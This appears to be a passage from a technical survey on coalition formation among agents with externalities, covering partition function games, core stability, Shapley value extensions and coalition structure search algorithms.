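If agents 1 and 2 form a coalition, agent 2 steps right and pushes the first tile into agent 1's hole. Stepping right and back adds 2 steps for agent 2 but saves agent 1 its 5 steps, so the pair gains 3. The tile is gone before agent 3 arrives, so agent 3 has to fetch the second tile and push it round a corner, which takes 10 steps. Measured as steps saved compared with acting alone, agent 3's value falls from 0 to −6.

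The coalition causes this externality by choosing a different tile. The goals are unchanged, and agent 1's hole gets filled either way.

### One door, two versions

Changing one goal can reverse the sign of an externality. Suppose, as an invented example, that opening a shut door lowers the opener's payoff by 3. Agents 1 and 2 would each gain 2 by walking through instead of going round. Neither opens it alone, since that would mean a net loss of 1, but as a pair they gain 4 and lose only 3.

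In the first version, agent 3 wants the door shut at the end of the day. A shut door is worth 5 to it, and it can shut the door for 2 after the others have gone through. In the second version, agent 3 also wants to walk through and would save 2 if the door were open.

| Coalition structure | Agent 3 wants the door shut | Agent 3 wants the door open |
|---|---|---|
| $\{1\}, \{2\}, \{3\}$ | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
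| $\{1,2\}, \{3\}$ | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
| $\{1,3\}, \{2\}$ | 5, 0 | 1, 2 |
| $\{2,3\}, \{1\}$ | 5, 0 | 1, 2 |
| $\{1,2,3\}$ | 5 | 3 |

When agents 1 and 2 merge, agent 3's value falls from 5 to 3 in the first version and rises from 0 to 2 in the second. The pair does the same thing and gains 1 in both versions, so someone who studied only agents 1 and 2 could not tell the versions apart.

A CFG also produces different errors in the two versions. In the first, the gamma value is 5 for agent 3 and 1 for the pair, so the structure $\{1,2\}, \{3\}$ looks best with a total of 6, but its true total is 4, the lowest of the five structures. In the second, the delta value of each single agent is 2, so leaving everyone separate appears to be worth 6, but nobody would open the door and the total would be 0.

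The merger has an externality only when the cost of opening the door is between 2 and 4. If the cost were 1, agent 1 or agent 2 would open the door alone. Agent 3 would then be worth 3 in the first version whether or not the other two merged, although their actions would still affect it. If the cost were more than 4, even the pair would leave the door shut.

For agents that would do any amount of work to reach their goals, Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest a remedy for harmful side effects. A "tidy" agent offers to clean up after itself, doing enough of the joint plan that the other agent's share is less work than acting alone. They report that two tidy agents can always reach an agreement as long as some joint plan achieves both goals.

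A similar rule would work for the door. If anyone who opens it must also shut it, the pair would lose 5 to save 4, so it doesn't open the door. Agent 3 is then worth 5 in both structures where it is on its own, and the CFG is exact. The rule doesn't help in the second version, where the side effect is a benefit and there is no harm to undo.

### Both signs at once

Suppose a fourth agent joins the first version of the door example and would also save 2 by walking through. When agents 1 and 2 merge, agent 3 loses 2 and agent 4 gains 2. The merger has externalities of both signs, so the game is in neither the positive nor the negative class.

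Banerjee and Kraemer (2010), in *Coalition Structure Generation in Multi-Agent Systems with Mixed Externalities*, argue that real domains often have mixed externalities. Rahwan and colleagues, by contrast, stress that nearly all their examples fall entirely into one class or the other. But most of those examples involve only one cause, such as overlapping goals or a shared resource, and a real system can easily have several.

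A single merger can help some agents and harm others. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's domains, agents move containers between warehouses with limited space, so each delivery frees a space in one warehouse and fills a space in another. If a merger leads to more shipments from the first warehouse to the second, it helps agents who need space in the first and harms those who need space in the second.

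Banerjee and Kraemer's model sorts agents into types that determine who helps or harms whom. Games with only positive or only negative externalities are special cases of this model. Banerjee and Kraemer also use the types to narrow the search for the best coalition structure.

The door example needs two types of agent, walkers and those who want the door shut. A merger of walkers can help other walkers and harm the agents who want the door shut. With two types, a modeller has to specify only four such relationships, even for hundreds of agents, whereas a PFG would need a value for every embedded coalition. This shorter description depends on a merger affecting all agents of the same type in the same direction, which the modeller has to check.

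Theoretical work has mostly treated positive and negative externalities separately. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe negative externalities as the mirror image of positive ones. When externalities are negative, the coalition's expected value lies between delta, the lower bound, and gamma, the upper bound. The structures that favour the coalition are now those with many separate groups, and their weight must fall as the number of players grows.

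When externalities have mixed signs, the gamma and delta values are no longer the lowest and highest values a coalition can have. In the earlier four-agent example, both rules value agent 1 at 1, but its value falls to 0 if only agents 2 and 4 merge. Any belief that gives this merger some probability therefore leads to an expected value below 1.

### Predicting the sign from the goals

The formula for $\varepsilon$ shows why a modeller can often predict its sign before measuring any values. The modeller only needs to know what the nonmembers will do differently after merging and whether this moves the world towards or away from the outsider's goal. In the door example, the goals show that agents 1 and 2 would merge to open the door, and agent 3's goal determines whether it gains or loses. The modeller needs the costs only to find out how much agent 3 gains or loses and whether the pair will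 act at all. This is the reasoning behind Sandholm and colleagues' remarks on conflicting and overlapping goals.

*Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) defines the sign of an externality from the joint actions open to a coalition, not from measured values. It compares the joint actions available when outsiders act with those available when outsiders do nothing. Externalities are negative if outsiders' actions can only remove options, and positive if they can only add them. The Tileworld fits neither definition, because an outsider who fills a hole uses up a tile that others might have pushed but also creates a square that others can walk across.

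Methods from computer planning can find such effects automatically. *Planning Games* (Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues, 2009) describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before an agent can take it), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The paper then links two agents in a graph if one agent's action can create or destroy a precondition for one of the other's actions. If the graph has no link between members and nonmembers, and nonmembers cannot directly achieve or undo the members' goals, the coalition's value is independent of outsiders.

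A link shows only that an effect is possible, and its direction can mislead. Agent 3 can shut the door only if it is open, so opening it creates a precondition for agent 3's action. A program that counted created preconditions as help would classify the opening as a benefit to agent 3, even in the version where agent 3 wants the door shut. The program would have to check agent 3's goal to tell whether the opening helps or harms it.

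To decide whether a plan is stable, Brafman and colleagues assume that when some agents abandon it, all the others do nothing. They reject the usual assumption that the others carry on as before, because the others' actions may need preconditions that the departing agents no longer supply. But assuming inaction also removes the side effects of the others' actions. Under this assumption, agent 3's value in the first version of the door example is 5, which is too high if the other two go ahead as a pair, and its value in the second version is 0, which is too low.

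The forecast is less reliable when agents with opposed goals merge. Suppose agent 1 can spend 3 to open the door, which would save it 4, but an open door would add 2 each to the heating costs of agents 2 and 3, who cannot shut it. On its own, agent 1 opens the door. If it merges with agent 2, opening the door would leave the pair 1 worse off, so they leave it shut and agent 3's value rises from −2 to 0. A merger of agents 1 and 3 helps agent 2 in the same way, and a merger of agents 2 and 3 changes nothing for agent 1. Every externality from mergers is therefore zero or positive, although the goals conflict. Rahwan and colleagues place systems with conflicting goals in the negative class, but this game is an exception. The sign depends on which goal prevails inside the merged coalition.

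Predictions of this kind also require the modeller to know the agents' true goals, which agents may have reason to hide. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's block examples, two agents who report honestly share the work equally and gain 4 each. If agent 1 pretends to have an easier goal, agent 2 does three quarters of the work. The only final state that satisfies both agent 2's goal and agent 1's pretended one also satisfies agent 1's real goal, so agent 1 gains 6. In task oriented domains, other agents cannot achieve a hidden goal by accident, because only the agent that hid a task will complete it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein were unable to design a negotiation procedure for state oriented domains that gives agents a compelling reason to reveal their true goals. In the second version of the door example, agent 3 has reason to hide that it wants to walk through, since agents 1 and 2 will open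 the door anyway and might otherwise ask it to contribute.

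## How do externalities change which coalitions last and who gets what?

In the three-agent resource game, the grand coalition earns 36, more than the agents can earn in total under any other arrangement. Whether they stay in it depends on what an agent would earn by leaving. The rules for computing coalition values give different figures for this, so each rule has its own core.

| Rule | One agent | A pair | Core |
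|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0 | 0 | Every division of 36 without negative shares |
| Gamma | 9 | 16 | Every division that gives each agent at least 9 |
| Delta | 16 | 16 | Empty |

Under alpha, even the division (36, 0, 0) is in the core, because an agent who leaves expects the other two to ruin the resource. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, work through the same game and call this prediction "clearly absurd". Under gamma, each agent needs at least 9 to stay, so the core contains the equal split (12, 12, 12) and some uneven ones, such as (18, 9, 9). The condition on pairs has no effect, since any two agents with at least 9 each already have more than the 16 they would get by leaving together. Under delta, each agent needs 16 to stay, which adds up to 48, more than the 36 available.

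The disagreement is about free-riding, or benefiting from other agents' restraint without showing any. When two agents merge and draw less, the third draws more and earns 16, twice as much as each merged agent. All three gain if everyone cooperates, but each would gain more if the other two cooperated without it. Delta values rest on the assumption that the other two would still cooperate, and gamma values on the assumption that they would not.

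### Why two agents lose by merging

The merged pair earns 2 less than its members earned separately. The pair would gain 2.25 if the third agent's draw stayed the same, but that agent's response lowers the pair's payoff by 4.25.

In *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) found this effect in Cournot's model of competing firms. They treated a merged firm as one player that runs several plants, and showed that some mergers reduce the merging firms' joint profits. In *Losses Due to Merger*, Cave (1980) discussed an early version of the result and observed that it contradicts the intuition that unity makes strength.

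Suppose $m$ of $n$ agents in the resource game merge. This leaves $n - m + 1$ coalitions, so the merger pays only if

$$\frac{144}{(n-m+2)^2} > m \cdot \frac{144}{(n+1)^2}.$$

Dunaway (2017), in *Horizontal Merger Paradox*, gives the share of agents that must merge:

$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{2n + 3 - \sqrt{4n+5}}{2n}.$$

The threshold is lowest with five agents, at exactly 80%. Four of the five earn 16 in total whether or not they merge. For a merger to be profitable, it must include at least 9 of 10 agents, or at least 17 of 20. With three or four agents, only a merger of all of them is profitable.

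This result depends on firms choosing quantities. If they instead sell differentiated products and choose prices, rivals respond to a merger by raising their own prices, which helps the merged firms. The merger is then profitable, but outsiders gain even more than insiders, so each firm would still rather let others merge. This free-riding can discourage even profitable mergers.

### Predicting the response to a departure

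Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed judging stability by the gamma-core, the core computed from gamma values. The main objection, from Ray and Vohra, is that the gamma rule fixes how outsiders will organise regardless of their preferences.

Their 1999 paper gives an example with a public good. Three agents earn 1 each if they all cooperate. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the one who left earns 2 and the others earn 0.25 each. If all three separate, nobody earns anything. The gamma value of a single agent is 0, so the division (1, 1, 1) is in the gamma-core. But the two remaining agents would rather stay together and earn 0.25 each than separate and earn 0, so an agent who leaves can count on getting 2.

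In the resource game, the same reasoning supports gamma, because the two remaining agents would rather separate. The agent who left then gets 9, less than its equal share of 12.

Kóczy applied this reasoning to the fishermen, and his recursive core extends it to games in general. A departing coalition expects the remaining agents to settle on an outcome in the core of their own smaller game, defined in the same way. For the resource game, the recursive core is the same as the gamma-core. For the public good, it is empty, like the delta-core, because each agent would need 2 to stay and they have only 3 in total.

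The remaining agents may have no stable outcome, which makes this definition difficult to apply. Suppose one of four agents leaves, and any two of the other three can earn 1 together, but all three can earn no more than that. As shown earlier, such a game has no division in the core, so the definition doesn't predict how the three will group themselves. Kóczy then treats every outcome as possible, and whether the departing agent expects to gain depends on whether it is optimistic or pessimistic.

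Ray and Vohra show in their later survey that neither optimism nor pessimism is reliable. In their example, agent 1 has a payoff of 1 and can make a move that lets agent 2 choose between two outcomes, which give agent 1 10 and 0 respectively. If agent 2 gets 10 from the first outcome and 20 from the second, an optimistic agent 1 makes the move and ends up with 0. If agent 2's payoffs are reversed, a pessimistic agent 1 keeps its 1 when it could have had 10. Agent 1 could avoid both mistakes by looking at agent 2's payoffs.

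### Agreements that can break up but not re-form

*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) describes negotiations that begin with all agents in one coalition. Any group can leave to form its own coalition, but groups never rejoin. The agents in each coalition choose their actions together, as a best reply to what the other coalitions do. A coalition structure is an equilibrium binding agreement if no group can gain by starting a split that ends in another stable structure.

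This definition works upwards from the structure in which everyone is alone, which is stable because no one is left to split off. Applied to a resource game with five agents, it gives these results:

| Coalition sizes | Payoff per member, in the same order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 each | Stable |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.88 in the pair, 5.76 for each single agent | The pair splits |
| 2, 2, 1 | 4.5 in each pair, 9 for the single agent | Stable |
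| 3, 1, 1 | 3 in the three, 9 for each single agent | The three split |
| 3, 2 | 5.33 in the three, 8 in the pair | One of the three leaves to earn 9 |
| 4, 1 | 4 in the four, 16 for the single agent | The four split into pairs |
| 5 | 7.2 each | One agent leaves to earn 9 |

The structure with two pairs is stable because if one pair split, the other would split too, and everyone would earn 4 instead of at least 4.5. The grand coalition is not stable, because an agent who leaves it can expect the others to split into two pairs and no further. The agents end up with 27 in total instead of 36.

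An agent that leaves would earn 9, which neither gamma nor delta predicts. Under gamma it expects to earn 4 by leaving, so it would stay. Under delta it expects 16, so it would leave.

Ray and Vohra analysed games with up to nine agents and found that the outcome must be inefficient with five, six, seven or eight agents, while some equilibrium is efficient for the other numbers. They explain this pattern by whether intermediate structures are stable. If none is, a departure from the grand coalition leads to complete collapse, so agents stay in it for fear of that collapse.

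Under Ray and Vohra's rules, once the agents in the five-agent game have split into two pairs and a single, they cannot reunite, even though all five could gain by doing so and sharing 36. The game is therefore a counterexample to the claim, often made by economists, that fully informed agents who can sign binding contracts will exploit every possible gain. The counterexample depends on the rule against reuniting. Ray and Vohra acknowledge this restriction, and also that their definition lets a departing group be very optimistic about which outcome will follow.

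In *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, Chander (2015) allows coalitions to merge again. Before moving, each agent compares its current payoff with its payoff at the end of the sequence of moves. An equal split is always stable in symmetric games where the grand coalition earns the most and larger coalitions earn less per member than smaller ones. These games include the resource game with any number of agents.

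With five agents, this contradicts the result from binding agreements. Suppose one agent leaves and the others form two pairs. In Chander's analysis, the paired agents give up their 4.5 each and separate, because all five agents would then earn 4 each and prefer to reunite for 7.2 each. The agent who left gains nothing in the end. The paired agents must accept a temporary loss and trust everyone to return. Chander's definition ignores that loss because it counts only final payoffs, but if reunion is slow or uncertain, the paired agents may prefer to keep their 4.5.

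### Bargaining over who joins

Ray and Vohra's 1999 paper models the negotiation itself. One agent proposes a coalition and says how its members would divide its value in each coalition structure that might result. The members answer in turn. If they all accept, they leave the bargaining for good and the remaining agents continue. Otherwise, the first agent to refuse makes the next proposal, after a delay that reduces everyone's payoff.

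In the public good example, an agent can leave at the start, and the other two will then form a pair. The three earn 2.5 in total instead of the 3 they could have earned. An obvious objection is that the pair could offer the third agent more than 2 to come back. Ray and Vohra reply that the agent has this bargaining power only because it left. If it returned, another agent could leave and gain the same advantage. They don't regard this reply as conclusive, and they describe their approach as one of many.

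The outcome also depends on who proposes. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, studies bargaining in which the next proposer is chosen at random after a refusal. Refusing then gives an agent less power, so the proposer can keep a larger share. The same game can have several equilibria, and identical agents can have different expected payoffs in some of them. Neither procedure is always more efficient than the other. Using a bargaining model therefore requires knowing the negotiation rules as well as the coalition values.

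### Agents who look one step ahead

*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) studies agents who consider only the immediate result of a departure. Each agent ranks whole coalition structures. A group that leaves a coalition expects its former partners to split up and all other coalitions to stay together, as in Hart and Kurz's gamma model.

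Even this simple rule can leave no stable structure. In one of their examples, three agents can form pairs but not a grand coalition. Agent 1 most wants to pair with agent 3, agent 3 with agent 2, and agent 2 with agent 1, and each prefers either partner to being alone. Whichever pair forms, the agent left out can attract one of its members. A single agent prefers the other two to be together, but this externality doesn't cause the instability, because the same cycle would occur if single agents didn't care what the others did.

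Bonifacio and colleagues prove that stable structures exist if two conditions hold. First, all the agents must agree on which few structures are best, though they may rank them differently. Second, for any two of these structures, the first must contain a coalition that is absent from the second and whose members all prefer the first. The core then consists of exactly these best structures.

The conditions are hard to meet. In the three-agent resource game with equal splits, each agent most prefers the structure in which the other two merge, so the agents don't agree on a short list of the best structures. The grand coalition is still stable under myopic expectations, because an agent who leaves expects to get 9 instead of 12.

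The assumption of myopia is also a weakness. In the public good example, an agent stays because it assumes that the other two will separate if it leaves, which would earn it 0. An agent that looked one step further would foresee that the other two will form a pair, and would leave to earn 2.

They show that a modeller can ignore externalities when working out which coalitions last if each agent cares first about its own coalition, and considers how the others are grouped only to choose between structures in which its own coalition is the same. Under this condition, removing the externalities doesn't change the sets of structures in which the agents can end up. The resource game doesn't meet the condition. An agent earns 12 in the grand coalition and either 9 or 16 alone, so whether it does better alone depends on how the others are grouped.

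### When every merger pays but the grand coalition does not

In a CFG, superadditivity guarantees that the grand coalition has the highest total value, because agents can form it through mergers that never reduce total value. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, credit Isa Hafalir with showing in 2007 that superadditivity does not guarantee this in partition function games.

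In an example from Montero, three agents earn 3 each when they are separate. Any pair earns 7 and leaves the third agent with 0, and all three together earn 8. Each merger benefits the coalitions that take part, since the pair's 7 is more than the 6 its members earned separately, and 8 is more than the 7 that the pair and the outsider earned between them. But the two mergers together reduce the agents' total from 9 to 8. In the first, the pair gains 1 and the outsider loses 3, and the second adds back only 1.

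In composite games, the grand coalition always earns at least as much as the agents earn separately, so no NFG can produce these values through them. Chan's theorem that every strictly superadditive PFG has an implementation can therefore hold only if "superadditive" covers more than pairwise mergers of coalitions.

Hafalir also gave a condition, similar to convexity, that is sufficient for the grand coalition to be efficient. (In a convex CFG, an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it.) The condition isn't necessary, since the grand coalition is also efficient in the resource game, which isn't even superadditive.

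The grand coalition also may not form even when it is efficient. Montero proves that her bargaining procedure reaches agreement without delay if every set of coalitions gains by merging while the others stay as they are. Even then, the agents may agree on a coalition structure that doesn't maximize total value.

### Rival extensions of the Shapley value

If the grand coalition does form, the agents can share its value fairly using the Shapley value, which depends on what the rest of a coalition would lose if an agent left. With externalities, this loss also depends on where the agent goes and how everyone else is grouped. Theorists have therefore proposed several extensions of the Shapley value, all of which match the original when there are no externalities.

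Take three agents whose grand coalition earns 12. Agent 1 earns 6 on its own if agents 2 and 3 have merged, and every other value is 0. Three of the extensions first reduce the PFG to a CFG and then compute the Shapley value. They differ only in the value $a$ that they give agent 1 on its own. Agent 1 contributes $a$ when it comes first, 0 when it comes second and 12 when it comes last, so the shares are

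$$\varphi_1 = 4 + \frac{a}{3}, \qquad \varphi_2 = \varphi_3 = 4 - \frac{a}{6}.$$

In *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, de Clippel and Serrano (2007) use each coalition's value when all nonmembers are separate, so $a = 0$. McQuillin uses the coalition's value when all nonmembers form one coalition, so $a = 6$. Macho-Stadler and colleagues take a weighted average of the coalition's value over all the ways nonmembers can group themselves. With two nonmembers the weights are equal, so $a = 3$. Roger Myerson proposed a fourth extension, with a different formula, in 1977.

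| Extension | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Clippel and Serrano | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Macho-Stadler and colleagues | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| McQuillin | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Myerson | 8 | 2 | 2 |

De Clippel and Serrano call their rule the externality-free value. They split an agent's move from one coalition to another into two steps, in which the agent first leaves to stand alone and then joins the other coalition. They count the first step's effect on the old coalition as the agent's marginal contribution and the second step's effect as an externality.

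They prove that theirs is the only rule that distributes the whole value, does not depend on the agents' names, and bases each agent's share only on that agent's marginal contributions. In the example, agent 1's 6 doesn't appear in any marginal contribution of agents 2 or 3, so their shares cannot depend on it. Since the three shares must add up to 12, agent 1's share cannot depend on it either.

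The result is hard on agent 1 if agents 2 and 3 would merge. The game doesn't determine whether they would, because they earn 0 either way. De Clippel and Serrano supplement the externality-free value with limits on how far externalities may move the shares. The limits come from requiring a rule to be monotonic, meaning that an agent's share never falls when its contributions, including the externality effects, rise. In the example, agent 1 may then get between 4 and 6, and each of the others between 3 and 4. The first three rules stay within these limits, but Myerson's does not.

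McQuillin defends his rule with a consistency test. The outcomes that a rule predicts for every coalition structure themselves form a PFG, and applying the rule to this new game should not change them. The externality-free value fails this test in the example. If agents 2 and 3 negotiate as one, agent 1 can get 6 without an agreement and the pair can get 0, so the two sides split the remaining 6 equally and end up with 9 and 3. If agent 1 instead pairs with either of them, the pair and the remaining agent get 6 each. If all three stay separate, each gets 4. Applying the externality-free value to these outcomes gives agent 1 a share of 5, and repeating the process gives 5.5, then 5.75, approaching the 6 that McQuillin's rule gives.

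McQuillin proves that the earlier extensions with explicit formulas lead to his own in this way. But his rule ignores every structure with three or more coalitions. He accepts that one could read the result as showing that no extension can both pass the test and use all the information in a PFG.

A more basic problem is that Myerson's rule can reduce an agent's share even when the agent's position is at least as good as before. If agent 1 could also earn 6 when everyone is separate, Myerson's rule would reduce its share from 8 to 6. The game would then have no externalities, so all four rules would give agent 1 a share of 6.

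The rules also agree on a larger class of games. De Clippel and Serrano consider any PFG that is the sum of two parts: a symmetric PFG $u$, whose values depend only on the sizes of the coalitions, and a CFG $v$. They prove that each agent must get

$$\frac{u(N)}{n} + \varphi_i(v)$$

under any rule that distributes the whole value, ignores names and depends only on an agent's contributions, with externality effects included. A game belongs to this class exactly when its externalities are symmetric. The example above does not, since only agent 1 is affected by a merger.

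Maskin's public goods game, in which pairs earn 12, 13 or 14 and the agent left out earns 9, belongs to the class. All three agents together earn 24, which the symmetric part divides equally, giving each agent 8. The other part is a CFG in which agents 1 and 3 earn 1 together, agents 2 and 3 earn 2, and all other values are 0. It changes the shares of agents 1, 2 and 3 by −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so they receive 7.5, 8 and 8.5.

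This agreement about fairness doesn't make the grand coalition last. Each agent would earn 9 by leaving if the other two stayed together, more than any of the three shares. According to McQuillin, Maskin argues that a value for games with externalities should not assume that agents achieve the highest total.

### Threats and the division of value

All these rules start from a PFG, so they cannot take account of a threat that an agent would not carry out whichever coalitions merged. Harsanyi's approach can include such threats because it starts from the NFG. It extends John Nash's two-player procedure. Each player first declares what it will do if negotiations fail. The players then agree on an efficient outcome and share what they gain compared with carrying out the threats.

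Harsanyi's approach uses the lead $d(S)$ that each coalition can guarantee over its nonmembers. Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of Threats*, prove that requirements like Shapley's determine a unique division based on these leads. With $\bar d_{i,k}$ for the average lead of the coalitions of $k$ agents that include agent $i$, its share is

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bar d_{i,k}.$$

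In the resource game, every lead is 0 except the grand coalition's 36, so each agent gets 12.

An invented example shows what the threats add. Three agents earn 4 each and gain nothing by cooperating. Agent 1 also has a switch that would lower every agent's payoff by 3, including its own. Agent 1 would never gain from using the switch, alone or in a coalition, so the PFG has no externalities and every extension of the Shapley value gives each agent 4.

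Using the switch cuts agent 1's deficit against the other two from 4 to 1, because it then has 1 and they have 2. A pair that includes agent 1 leads by 4, and the grand coalition leads by 12. Agent 1's share is therefore $(-1 + 4 + 12)/3 = 5$, and the others get 3.5 each. If using the switch reduced agent 1's own payoff by at least 6, the threat would gain it nothing and each agent would get 4.

Alpha values reflect the threat of the switch but not the harm it would do to the agents using it. Agent 2 alone has an alpha value of 1 because agents 1 and 3 might use the switch against it, although this would hurt agent 3 just as much. The resulting Shapley value is (7, 2.5, 2.5), however much using the switch would reduce agent 1's payoff.

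Harsanyi's approach assumes that agents can commit to their threats. If negotiations failed, agent 1 would lose 3 by carrying out its threat, so agents 2 and 3 might refuse to pay. Kohlberg and Neyman give another reason economists have rarely used the approach: the older definition for more than two players was ad hoc and hard to apply.

Laboratory experiments have tested whether taking threats into account improves predictions of how people divide money. *A test of the characteristic function and the Harsanyi function* (1987) reports an experiment on normal form games with side payments that compared three ways of assigning values to coalitions: worst-case values with randomised actions, worst-case values without them, and Harsanyi's threat function. The choice between the first two can matter a great deal, as the earlier example of two firms choosing loading bays showed.

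The experiment tested six theories, each pairing one set of values with one of two methods of division, the Shapley value or the nucleolus. The nucleolus is the division that makes the worst-off coalition's shortfall as small as possible, then the next worst-off coalition's, and so on. Three theories predicted payoffs best: the Shapley value and the nucleolus based on Harsanyi's function, and the Shapley value based on worst-case values with randomised actions. Both theories that excluded randomised actions did worse, as did the nucleolus based on worst-case values with randomised actions.

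In *Modeling Strategic Threats*, Sakurai (1990) compared von Neumann and Morgenstern's characteristic function with Harsanyi's in a competitive experiment. Harsanyi's function described the outcomes significantly more accurately, and Sakurai concluded that threats may be an important factor in modelling cooperative games. The 1987 results suggest that this advantage depends partly on the method of division, since worst-case values did about as well when combined with the Shapley value and randomised actions. Both experiments compared ways of modelling hostile nonmembers and did not test gamma or delta values, so they don't show whether bargainers care more about threats or about what outsiders would do in their own interest.

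## What does it cost to store and solve the richer models?

A modeller who knows that nonmembers affect a coalition's value may still choose a CFG because the alternatives are too large to write down. A CFG for $n$ agents needs $2^n - 1$ values, one for each nonempty set of agents. If every agent has $m$ actions, an NFG needs $n \cdot m^n$ payoffs, one per agent for each of the $m^n$ combinations of actions.

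A PFG needs one value for each embedded coalition. With $n$ agents there are $B(n+1) - B(n)$ of these, where the Bell number $B(n)$ is the number of coalition structures for $n$ agents. To see why, consider adding one more agent to a structure. The new agent can form a coalition by itself, which gives $B(n)$ new structures, or join an existing coalition, which gives one new structure for each embedded coalition. Together these make up all $B(n+1)$ structures for $n+1$ agents. A PFG with four agents therefore needs $52 - 15 = 37$ values.

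| Agents | CFG | PFG | NFG, 2 actions each | NFG, 10 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 37 | 64 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 562,595 | 10,240 | $10^{11}$ |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.1 \times 10^7$ | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |

Rahwan and colleagues estimate that a PFG with 20 agents needs 394 terabytes of memory, which allows only about one byte per value. At the more usual eight bytes, the values would take about 3.4 petabytes.

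For any fixed number of actions per agent, the PFG eventually becomes larger than the NFG as agents are added. With two actions each, 20 agents have an NFG of 21 million numbers, which fits easily on a laptop. The NFG can be smaller because it doesn't list what happens under each grouping. The modeller has to work that out by solving composite games, and a full PFG for 20 agents requires about $5.2 \times 10^{13}$ of them. Gamma values alone require $2^n - n$ composite games, about a million for 20 agents, and delta values alone require $2^{n-1}$, about half a million.

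Representing a PFG as an NFG can require storing far more numbers. In Chan's construction, each agent chooses among the $2^{n-1}$ coalitions it belongs to, so a game with four agents needs $4 \times 8^4 = 16{,}384$ payoffs to reproduce the PFG's 37 values.

Sandholm and colleagues show that finding the best coalition structure is NP-complete even in a CFG, so no efficient general method is known. In 1999, they judged that checking every structure was practical only for fewer than about 15 agents.

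### A guarantee from a small part of the search

Sandholm and colleagues proved that a search is guaranteed to find a structure with at least $1/n$ of the highest possible total by checking only the grand coalition and every division of the agents into two coalitions. That makes $2^{n-1}$ structures, which is 0.44% of all structures with 10 agents and 0.000001% with 20.

The proof assumes that no coalition has a negative value. Let $P^*$ be the best structure, $S$ the most valuable coalition in it, and $Q$ a structure the search has checked that also contains $S$. There always is one, because every coalition other than the grand coalition appears in a division into two. Writing $V$ for the total value of a structure,

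$$V(P^*) \le n \cdot v(S) \le n \cdot V(Q).$$

The first inequality holds because $P^*$ has at most $n$ coalitions, none worth more than $S$. The second holds because $S$ has the same value in $Q$ as in $P^*$, and the rest of $Q$ is worth at least 0. The proof uses the CFG assumption in this second step.

Improving on the factor $n$ requires more search. For example, if each of four agents is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth 0, the best total is 4, but structures with one or two coalitions total at most 1. Sandholm and colleagues also prove that any other search must check more structures than this one to give any guarantee.

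Checking one more structure, in which every agent is alone, cuts the factor to about $n/2$. The single agents in $P^*$ then count as one item, because the search has covered their combined value, and every other coalition in $P^*$ has at least two members.

The condition on negative values matters more than the paper suggests. Sandholm and colleagues propose removing negative values by adding the same constant to every coalition's value, and describe the new game as strategically equivalent. But this favours structures with many coalitions. Suppose two agents are worth −1 each alone and −1.5 together, so merging is better. Adding 1.5 to each value gives a total of 1 for the separate agents and 0 for the pair, which reverses the ranking. Adding a constant for each member of a coalition preserves the ranking, because every structure's total rises by the same amount. However, the guarantee then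 applies to the raised totals, not the original ones.

In a PFG, the second inequality would need $w(S; P^*) \le w(S; Q)$, which may not hold. Suppose a search with three agents has checked the grand coalition and the three structures with a pair, and has found no value above 1. In a CFG, the remaining structure could be worth at most 3, because the structures already checked include each agent's value alone, but in a PFG each agent could be worth 1,000 when all three are separate.

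The same is true of any structure in any PFG. Each of its values is an entry that no other structure uses, so the other structures provide no information about it. Without further assumptions, a search that skips even one structure cannot guarantee anything.

### Why the fastest algorithms need a CFG

Dynamic programming is the other main approach to CFGs. Starting with the smallest sets of agents, the algorithm finds the most each set can earn, either as one coalition or split into two parts it has already solved. Each agent can be in the first part, in the second part or outside the set, so there are about $3^n$ cases. For 20 agents this is 3.5 billion cases, compared with $5.2 \times 10^{13}$ coalition structures.

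The dynamic programming method works because the best way to divide a set of agents does not depend on what the other agents do, and does not affect them. Both conditions can fail when there are externalities. In the resource game with four agents, suppose agents 3 and 4 are separate. Agents 1 and 2 earn a combined 11.52 apart and 9 together, so dynamic programming would keep them apart. But their merger raises the payoffs of agents 3 and 4 from 5.76 to 9 each, and the total for all four agents from 23.04 to 27.

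Recent algorithms still assume a CFG. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents SEFAR, an exact algorithm that saves time by dividing only sets of agents of certain sizes. With four agents, for example, dividing only the sets of two and four is enough to reach every structure. SEFAR chooses these sizes in advance and runs several searches in parallel. It also discards groups of structures whose highest possible total value is below the best found so far.

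The algorithm's worst-case running time is still proportional to $3^n$, but it is faster in practice. Without the discarding step, it took 7.9 seconds for 22 agents, compared with 24.7 and 19.8 seconds for two earlier dynamic programming algorithms. With the step, it matched or beat the leading exact algorithms on most of the nine kinds of random game tested, although one of those algorithms, ODP-IP, was faster on one kind. A PFG for 22 agents has about $4 \times 10^{16}$ values, so just reading the input would take far longer than any of these searches.

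Sandholm also co-wrote *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025), which is for larger numbers of agents. The SEFAR paper defines its problem with one value per coalition and lists this algorithm among the methods for solving it.

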